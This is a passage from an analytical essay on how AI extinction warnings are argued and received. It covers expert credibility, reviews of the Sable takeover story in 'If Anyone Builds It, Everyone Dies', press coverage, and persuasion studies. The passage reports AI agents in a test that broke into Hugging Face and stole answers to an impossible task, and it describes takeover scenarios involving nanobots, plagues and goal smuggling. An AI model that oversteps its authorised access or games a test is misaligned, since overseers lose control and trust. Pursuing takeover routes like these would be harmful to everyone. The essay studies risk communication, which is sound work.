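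Whether Coxon is an expert depends on the claim. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill us all by the end of the decade. He had worked among them, so he was a good witness to what they believe, and his Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. But three years of training language models would not make him an authority on pathogens or missile systems.

Nobody has direct experience of superintelligence, so someone who says only that it would win isn't contradicting any experts. Once the speaker names a weapon, the claim enters a field with its own specialists, who can question the speaker's expertise. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on nuclear risk, told CNN that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. Chemists can make the same complaint about people who bring up nanobots. Listeners who can follow the reasons don't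 need to rely on the speaker's credentials, but few can follow a dispute about how carbon bonds to diamond.

Some critics suspect the people giving these warnings of an ulterior motive. Philip Ball describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed on the rest of us, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. Osterhout reports that some people called Coxon's post a marketing ploy. Suspicion is reasonable when a company advertises how dangerous its own product might become. There is less reason to suspect Coxon, since he had just quit, and hardly any to suspect Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to ban what the companies are trying to build.

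### Clouds of nanobots

Even people who accept the argument can find the scenarios silly. In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that when somebody first told him about the danger, ten years earlier, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read Bostrom's book and took the argument seriously, but he couldn't picture the world in which it was true.

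One man recalls that people who worked on AI risk advised him to make the danger concrete by imagining a superintelligence killing everyone with nanobots. Picturing this didn't make the danger feel any more real to him. He remembers looking out of a bus at farmland and wondering whether he was supposed to imagine it covered in computers. One night he asked a person passing through the office kitchen how to imagine the AI killing us, and the person answered "whirling knives".

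According to Carlsmith, an abstract argument can change our estimates and even our actions without changing our gut feelings, which respond to things we can see. He had already expected AI to become as capable as the newer chatbots, but encountering them still brought his gut feelings somewhat closer to that expectation.

He thinks that is a reason not to treat the feeling as evidence. If you expect something to happen, and you know it will worry you when it does, you should already be nearly that worried. In symbols, where E is the expected event,

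P(doom) = P(E) × P(doom | E) + P(not E) × P(doom | not E)

Suppose you are 90% sure that very capable AI will arrive. You know that once you saw it you would put the risk of disaster at 20%, and that otherwise you would put it at 2%. (I have invented these numbers, as with the earlier examples.)

 Your estimate today should then be

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.18

If your gut puts it near zero because you haven't seen the AI yet, your gut is behind.

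The calculation works only if the evidence would justify 20%. People can also frighten themselves for bad reasons, and a vivid story can make a danger feel real without making it more likely, as the forecasters in Istanbul showed. A feeling that the nanobots are unreal may also have a sound basis, such as noticing that the story jumps from a mixture in a test tube to a working factory. A person can check by asking which part of the story seems wrong. If they can't name one, their feeling is better evidence about the image than about the risk.

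### What reviewers made of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares had plenty of warning that readers might laugh at nanobots. In the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a disease does the early damage and the molecular machines appear only at the end. Collier still singled out the machines, but other reviewers criticized other details.

James Ball called the book a blend that included "third-rate sci-fi", and summed up the plot as an AI killing off humanity with a "mega-cancer". His summary leaves out the stage at which the disease spares enough people to keep the power on until robots can take over. That stage answers a serious objection, so omitting it makes the plot sound more foolish than it is. Short reviews nearly always have to cut such details, so an author who uses a plot twist to answer an objection should expect reviewers to leave the answer out.

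Ball also noticed that sceptics in the book's parables tend to scoff at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly. His complaint is partly about taste, but it is also valid because the author of a parable decides who turns out to be right. The sceptic's death can therefore illustrate the argument without supporting it.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who had worked on *AI 2027*, found Sable's story "unnecessarily dramatic". The AI runs for only sixteen hours, smuggles its goals into another model, steals cryptocurrency and recruits people who think it is their boyfriend. He wrote that each twist gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing sounds crazy. He thinks any story about superintelligence will sound like science fiction, but he wanted the kind in which everything seems "eerily normal" given the technology, closer to *The Martian* than to *Star Wars*.

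Alexander's main objection was to the technique that lets Sable think much better by running on many more processors at once. He called it a deus ex machina because it moves the story from a world of many AIs improving over years to one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous, though he didn't find the technique especially implausible. He expects the first world and Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the second, so the story assumes the point they disagree on. This complaint does bear on the argument, because if the technique is likely, the book should have defended it, and if it isn't, the story shows less than it seems to.

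A sympathetic reviewer on LessWrong replied that signs of such a technique had appeared in real products, such as Google DeepMind's Deep Think, since Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story. The reviewer also said they included the twists to deliberately make things hard for the AI. Alexander thought the story no longer needed the twists, since companies would happily give AI control. The LessWrong reviewer expected that many readers who know little about AI would still assume people wouldn't be stupid enough to do that.

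The two reviewers had different readers in mind. A plot device that bores someone who has followed the subject for twenty years may answer a newcomer's first question. The LessWrong reviewer also warned that with any scenario, someone may find one silly part and use it to dismiss every danger.

Collier, who worries about superintelligence, thought some elements of the story sounded plausible, but she objected to the idea that the details don't matter. She argued that slightly different takeover stories lead to quite different research and policies. The Sable story depends on one AI improving very fast, and if several AIs improve gradually, people have more chances to catch them. She noted that Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both recommend the book to general readers while doubting some of its details. She didn't think that was good enough, because the proposals at the end of the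 book depend on those details.

Collier and Alexander make much the same criticism, and neither needs the ridicule to make it. Collier's objection to the speed of the story would be just as strong without the joke about diamond in her review.

The reviewer for the newsletter Transformer praised how Yudkowsky and Soares explain why nobody can predict a superintelligence's method, including their comparison to the Aztecs facing guns, but complained that their book's "fantasy-novel flourishes" don't "project competence". One reader asked in the comments whether the reviewer disagreed with any of the arguments. That is a fair question, although a book meant to change government policy does need to seem competent to people in government.

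The most favourable account of the story came from a reviewer who already accepted its point. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls it a "sci-fi parable", which the reviewer doesn't mean as an insult. The reviewer stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't predicting this particular sequence of events, and recommends the book to anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could kill us.

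The reviewer prefers a more everyday comparison, in which small children plan to trap a parent and eat ice cream but don't know what would give them away. A child can be astonished when the parent works out what happened from a pool of superglue on the floor, more on the child's hands and a missing tube in the garage. People planning to contain a superintelligence might be in the child's position. Nothing in the comparison sounds like science fiction, and it shows how hard it is to outwit a much better planner. But parents already have money, car keys and control of the house, so the comparison assumes some of the power that the nanobots were supposed to explain.

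### September 2026

Coxon posted his warning on 8 September 2026. Within three days it had more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Yudkowsky had named the date "Happy Coxon Day". Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Journalists then had to explain to a large audience how AI could do this.

Coxon had given few details. *How AI Could Kill Us All*, Michael Klare's (2026) article in The Nation, quotes his warning about systems that could "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power. He didn't describe what an AI would do with these abilities. He later wrote that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity. According to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, he added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

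Reporters chose the scenarios themselves. CNN asked how software, however powerful, would kill 8.3 billion people in ten years. Scripps News carried the CNN story as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The story compares the prediction to Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars, about which one can at least ask specific questions, such as what vehicle and lander would be used. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz published its own list of scenarios in *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo* ("Experts described how AI could wipe out humanity").

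| Where the story appeared | Scenarios | Doubts it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times (Associated Press) | Nuclear winter, bioweapons, runaway AI, takeover of the internet | The arguments are "sci-fi"; taking over the whole internet is far-fetched |
| Scripps News (CNN) | A synthetic plague, robots, nuclear weapons | Making and spreading a virus is hard; Musk's robots are late; nuclear systems are cut off from the internet |
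| volny.centrum.cz | Disinformation, nuclear weapons, biological weapons | A really clever AI would see that it and humans need each other |

Neither the Associated Press nor CNN mentioned nanobots. The AP story came closest, with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, but that illustrates the AI's goal rather than a weapon it would use.

In his CNN interview, Soares expressed the idea behind nanobots in less exotic language. He suggested that an AI might make its own life forms in an automated biological laboratory, and described robots that build more robots as "a new mechanical life form". He also said the real worry was an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and end up with more advanced weapons than ours. His account is close to item 2 of *AGI Ruin*, but leaves out the diamond.

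Scenarios involving familiar weapons drew objections to particular steps, which most people who laugh at nanobots don't offer. One reason is that reporters can easily find someone who knows about missiles or viruses. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, pointed out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. He added that designs for chemical weapons are already public, and that laws and supply controls keep the weapons rare.

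They are also objections to an AI working with today's equipment and safeguards. Soares replied that he was worried about an AI able to get round them. Xing called this sort of appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He considered it acceptable in a debate but not as a basis for law, where he wanted a chain of physical evidence. Khlaaf made the related charge that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Barnett and colleagues made the same charge against the book.

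The harshest dismissal came from Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He told the Associated Press that the arguments don't "hold water", are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He thought AI companies found the arguments useful for recruiting. Only the first remark is about whether the arguments are sound, and the story gives no reason for it. The others are about genre, audience and motive, and could all be correct even if the danger were real.

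Members of the public made a milder version of the same complaint. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a reposted set of readers' questions, one person asks how AI would "actually kill me" and finds the reports "too wooly" to take seriously. Another asks whether an AI that wiped us out would break down with nobody to maintain its power supply. This reader independently raised the objection that persuaded Yudkowsky to prefer nanobots to a plague. One of the journalists who answered said they would look to science fiction more than news articles for the answer.

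### Break-ins instead of nanobots

By then, people who wanted to warn the public could cite real incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests.

Klare opens with headlines about these events. He then asks how we know that AI is likely to pursue its own interests, and cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence. Volny.centrum.cz also describes the break-in as a warning sign before discussing nuclear winter. It reports that more than a thousand agents took part in a kind of secret society, exchanging over 70,000 messages on a hidden forum.

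Both articles describe a real incident first, but they still rely on hypothetical weapons. The incident supports an earlier part of the argument, that an AI might act in ways its makers didn't authorise. To kill people, the AI would need bombs, germs or something else that no AI has used. The break-ins are relevant mainly to the first of the seven stages in Yudkowsky's 2022 plan, in which the AI gets access to the internet. They don't show whether it could build a factory out of proteins.

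Critics dispute even the smaller lesson. Formosa Deportiva says that many industry warnings rest on a few incidents with "cherrypicked details". It argues that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, as people had told them to. Its sources warn against attributing intentions to AI, partly because doing so helps companies that want favourable regulation.

That is a good answer to Klare, who writes that superintelligent AI has its own "aspirations and preferences", because one incident in a hacking test can't establish that. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the incident is close to what they fear, which is an AI that pursues an assigned goal by means its makers never approved. This requires neither malice nor a secret purpose. OpenAI had told the agents to carry out difficult cyberattacks within a closed environment, and nobody had told them to attack another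 company.

According to volny.centrum.cz, the agents had received an impossible task by mistake and decided that the fastest solution was to steal the answers from elsewhere. This account partly supports both sides, since the agents were trying to pass the test, as the journalists say, but chose the theft themselves.

In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Peter Hall reports that security specialists drew a more modest conclusion, arguing that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight and not for panic. Someone can accept that without deciding whether extinction is likely, because it is a problem either way when one company's test software breaks into another company.

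Listeners can't dismiss the Hugging Face break-in as science fiction, as they can with diamondoid bacteria. But a speaker who uses it has to defend a different step, the long one from stealing access to computers to taking control of the world. Nanobots were an attempt to explain that step, so a listener who hears about the break-in and asks "but how?" is asking for a similar mechanism.

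## Do concrete scenarios persuade people?

People who name a mechanism when asked how an AI could kill everyone presumably expect it to make the warning more persuasive, but nobody seems to have tested this. A direct test would warn one group that a superintelligence could kill everyone, give another group the same warning with nanobots in it, and compare their responses. Researchers have instead compared a story about one victim with statistics, alarming headlines with hopeful ones, and messages about extinction with messages about jobs. These studies provide only indirect evidence about whether mentioning nanobots persuades people.

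They also measured different things. A scenario can get people's attention, change how likely they think a takeover is, or help them understand why anyone expects one, and it can do any of these without the others. Diamondoid bacteria have attracted attention, but a person could remember them for years, and even believe in them, while mistakenly thinking the whole worry is about nanotechnology.

### One victim or many

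Tabi Ward's honours thesis, summarised in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, comes closest to comparing a concrete warning with an abstract one. Ward and her collaborators recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. All the stories raised readers' concern, but the single-victim versions raised it more than the statistical ones.

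The difference was small, with a regression coefficient of 0.06, a standard error of 0.03 and a p-value of 0.016. Readers also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid. (One caption in the summary reverses this, apparently by mistake.) When the researchers controlled for vividness, the difference fell to 0.02, which could easily be chance. They concluded that vividness explained the effect. That may be right, but readers might also call a story vivid because it worried them.

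The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only story set in a hypothetical future, and the others came from news reports. This suggests that a story can work even if nothing like it has happened. But nerve agents exist and most readers have heard of them, so we can't infer from this result how people would react to a weapon that nobody has built.

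The summary also suggests that readers will struggle to see the danger in asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, Yudkowsky's frequent example. It recommends Karnofsky's scenario instead, in which AIs earn money and rent computers until there are billions of them. Ward tested neither example. The advice sounds sensible, but billions of AIs are more like the statistics in her experiment than the identifiable victims. The summary acknowledges that extinction is hard to present through an identifiable victim, because it would affect everyone and hasn't happened. A writer could still follow one person through a takeover, but the best-known stories, about Turry and Sable, follow the AI.

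### Headlines and articles

The largest experiments used much less detail. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people forget present problems such as biased software. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in all, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

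The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which was much higher throughout. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi argued that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This answers a common complaint about warnings of extinction, but it leaves open whether describing a specific mechanism, such as nanobots, makes a warning more persuasive. A headline can mention a catastrophe but can hardly explain how it would happen. The experiments also compared different topics, and testing the effect of detail would require comparing two versions of the same warning.

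Reading longer texts can change some opinions and leave others mostly unchanged. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterward, participants had a much worse view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make it safe.

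Hou and colleagues reported these changes as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the results fit an effect than no effect. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to takeover, whether humans might lose control of AI. The questions about control and testing differed before and after the reading, which could partly explain either result. The question about society stayed the same, so that finding is the more reliable of the two clear ones, although this part of the analysis had no comparison group.

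In the main part of the same study, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, and it made little difference whether the text described the software in human terms. This weakly supports the idea that general readers respond more to a warning's subject than to its wording. If so, changing "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" may matter less to them than it did to the people arguing about it online. However, Hou and colleagues did not compare familiar and unfamiliar names for the same thing.

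### Arguments with no scenario

Speakers would have less need of concrete scenarios such as nanobots if abstract arguments persuaded people well. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal attempt to test whether they do. The researchers surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave people substantially disempowered, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. One reader recalled that the arguments contained no concrete examples.

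In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate afterwards, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs. Estimates rose by about 1.3% on average. In the first round, where each argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Several people lowered their estimate even though they said they found the argument fairly compelling.

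One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it came third from last at raising their estimates. This makes it hard to trust small differences between the real arguments. The most effective ones concerned human processes getting out of hand, such as people using catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a new species or a hostile agent did somewhat worse. That pattern would fit the view that familiar dangers are more convincing, but AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and its 500 respondents were divided among eleven arguments, or only about 45 each.

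People also gave much lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, which included "under 1%", than when they answered in other ways. The answer format therefore affects survey results on how likely the public thinks extinction is.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds produces much larger reported effects. In a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants reported more concern about catastrophic risks after spending about three minutes with educational material. But participants can usually tell which answer the researcher wants. AI Impacts used a better method, asking for the estimate itself twice, and found much less change.

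### An evening with Nate Soares

At least one survey has measured an audience's views before and after a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before taking questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from the 89 people, out of about 180 attendees, who completed the survey both before and after the event.

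The 89 respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with the largest changes among newcomers. Twenty-nine respondents raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
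|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

People who attend a talk with this title are not typical, and they began with an average estimate of about 50%. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave 5% to a similar question that did not assume companies would go unimpeded. There was no comparison group at Harvard, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result. The drop among the experts comes from two people.

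Even so, newcomers at Harvard shifted their views much more than AI Impacts' respondents did. One possible explanation is that Soares was there to answer the counterarguments Kestin raised, while AI Impacts presented counterarguments in its first round without replies. A commenter on the AI Impacts poll had suggested following each counterargument with a reply. But the two audiences also differed in many other ways. The survey had no questions about mechanisms, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind because of nanobots, the disease in the Sable story or some argument that mentioned neither.

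### Dangers people already believe in

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject for public messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction but argue that people will demand regulation sooner if they hear about jobs and children. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 short messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

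Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues take this to mean that extinction is too abstract. They point out that nobody has been taken apart by "swarms of nanomachines", and they think *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to people who underestimate exponential growth.

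The survey tested neither nanomachines nor *AI 2027*. It compared themes, so it doesn't show whether a convincing mechanism would help or hurt an extinction message. It also forced people to choose, so the last-placed theme could still have persuaded some of them. And being willing to sign a petition about jobs is different from believing that AI will take your job. Someone could think extinction quite likely and still choose the jobs message because a petition about jobs might do some good.

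Vivid messages weren't always effective either. One of the least effective was a very short story about someone whose AI therapist made them "doubt what's even real anymore". This seems to conflict with Ward's result, but Ward gave people a whole story and measured their concern, whereas this message was a single sentence compared with three others.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an exception to their rule, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They think it did so because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a speaker who wants to be believed should choose a weapon whose effects people have already seen.

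Polls give some idea of which dangers people think could end humanity. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In a 2023 YouGov poll, reported by Rethink Priorities (2024), about 17% chose AI or robots. These questions list AI as an alternative to the other dangers and don't cover how it would kill anyone. A person who thinks a nuclear war could end humanity may still find it far-fetched that an AI would start one.

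Many people who reject warnings about extinction from AI have objections that describing a takeover mechanism wouldn't answer. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities looked at why some Americans disagreed and found that the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 8.8% thought people would keep it under control, and 5% thought it wasn't capable of causing harm. A nanobot scenario might help persuade the 5% and some of the 23.4%, but it wouldn't do much to persuade someone who thinks climate change is more urgent.

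### Imagining the outcome

Psychology experiments suggest that picturing an outcome makes it seem more likely. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election, and each group tended to think the victory it had imagined was more likely. In a 1991 review of such studies, Derek Koehler argued that explaining or imagining an outcome requires people to treat it as true for a while, which raises their confidence in it, and that considering an alternative can undo the effect. AI Impacts may have seen something similar when it added counterarguments.

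An election is easy to picture, though, and both results were plausible before anyone imagined them. When the man on the bus tried to picture nanobots, it had no effect on him. Asking an audience to imagine something they can barely picture might not help, and might even convince them that it couldn't happen.

Stories can also persuade by absorbing people. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that readers who were more absorbed in a story tended to agree more with the beliefs it implied, whether or not it was labelled as fiction. Absorbed readers also marked fewer passages as seeming false. This suggests that whether an implausible detail spoils the rest of a story may depend on whether the reader is absorbed before reaching it. But the cause could run the other way, because a detail that seems false can break a reader's absorption, and people who already agree with a story may become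 absorbed more easily. None of the AI studies tested this by adding one implausible detail to an otherwise identical story.

A newer experiment, *The As-If Machine* (2026), had participants work with an AI system to write about their own lives under a different policy on science funding (1,007 people) or satellite cybersecurity (894 people). Others read an expert's vignette on the same subject. Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the vignette did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, a difference of 0.36 means the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the readers did.

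Support for the policies changed less consistently. Compared with the vignette, the personal story moved attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the effect for science funding was 0.10 and not statistically significant. So a danger can feel closer without changing a person's views on policy much, and feeling close is different from seeming probable.

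Asking people to write about their own lives in a takeover scenario might work better for some scenarios than others. People would find it hard to do this for a world where everyone dies at the same moment. A slow loss of control would give them much more to write about, such as their job, their bank or an election in which their vote no longer mattered.

### Fewer than ten listeners

The only direct comparison of nanobots with another mechanism seems to be an anecdote. The LessWrong commenter who proposed a plague with a captive workforce had told that story to fewer than ten people. The commenter thought it had "maybe been more convincing" than nanotechnology and that listeners found it less like science fiction.

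The sample is tiny, but the way the commenter chose it is a bigger problem. The commenter told the plague story to people who were already very sceptical of nanotechnology and still wanted an example. Almost any second example would look good by comparison, because these listeners had just rejected the first. Someone who began with plagues and offered nanobots to the people who weren't convinced might get the opposite impression. The commenter also judged the reactions, and polite listeners can seem more persuaded than they are.

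Another participant in the discussion reported success with the idea of an AI rapidly improving viruses, by which they meant that people had taken them seriously and apparently changed their priorities. This experience is useful for anyone planning how to explain AI risk in casual conversation. It is weaker evidence about the public than any of the surveys, but it does address whether concrete scenarios persuade people.

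### An experiment that would help

A proper test could give everyone in the main groups the same short explanation of why a superintelligence might be misaligned, why it might want people out of the way, and why it would first need a way to keep its hardware running without them. Only the part about how it wins would differ between groups.

| Group | How the AI wins |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | A much better planner finds a way, and nobody can say which |
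| Nanobots | Microscopic machines kill everyone, then build what the AI needs |
| Familiar mechanism | A disease kills most people, and robots that people have already built keep the power on |
| Several mechanisms | Nanobots, a disease, hacked robots or a gradual handover of control, any of which would be enough |
| Comparison | A text of the same length about something else |

The researchers would ask everyone, before and after reading, how likely an AI takeover is *by any means*. If they asked the nanobot group only about nanobots, they would be comparing answers to different questions. They could ask about the particular mechanism afterwards and count how many people violated the conjunction rule by rating takeover by that mechanism as more likely than takeover in general.

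The groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For a difference of 0.2 that is 392 people, and for 0.1 it is 1,568, or about 7,840 across all five groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that over their three experiments, so it is expensive but possible.

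To measure understanding, a survey needs separate questions whose answers don't depend on whether the reader agrees. It could ask whether the AI in the text has to hate people, whether the writer predicted this mechanism or offered it as an example, and why the AI couldn't simply kill everyone tomorrow. A reader who answers these correctly and puts the risk at 1% has understood the argument better than one who was persuaded and now wants to ban nanotechnology.

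A second stage could test how objections to the examples affect people's estimates. Half the nanobot group would read titotal's main objections, and half the plague group would read Buterin's. Everyone would then estimate the chance of takeover again. If the nanobot readers who saw the objections gave lower estimates than the group that never heard a mechanism, naming nanobots would have made the case less persuasive overall. If their estimates barely changed, the researchers could ask why. Some readers might have understood that the argument didn't depend on nanobots, and others might just have ignored the chemistry.

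Attention is harder to study with paid participants, because they read whatever they are given. Advertisements would be a better test. In a field study of 221,829 people, Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues varied how specific the messages in Facebook advertisements were to study what makes people look for information about COVID-19 risks. Researchers could do the same with one-line versions of the takeover stories and count how many people click through to the explanation.

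Researchers should also measure participants' views again a month later. Ward, AI Impacts, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all took their second measurement soon after people had read or heard the material, when even a weak argument is still fresh. Each mechanism should have several texts by different writers, because with only one apiece, a plague story could persuade more people than a nanobot story just because it was better written.
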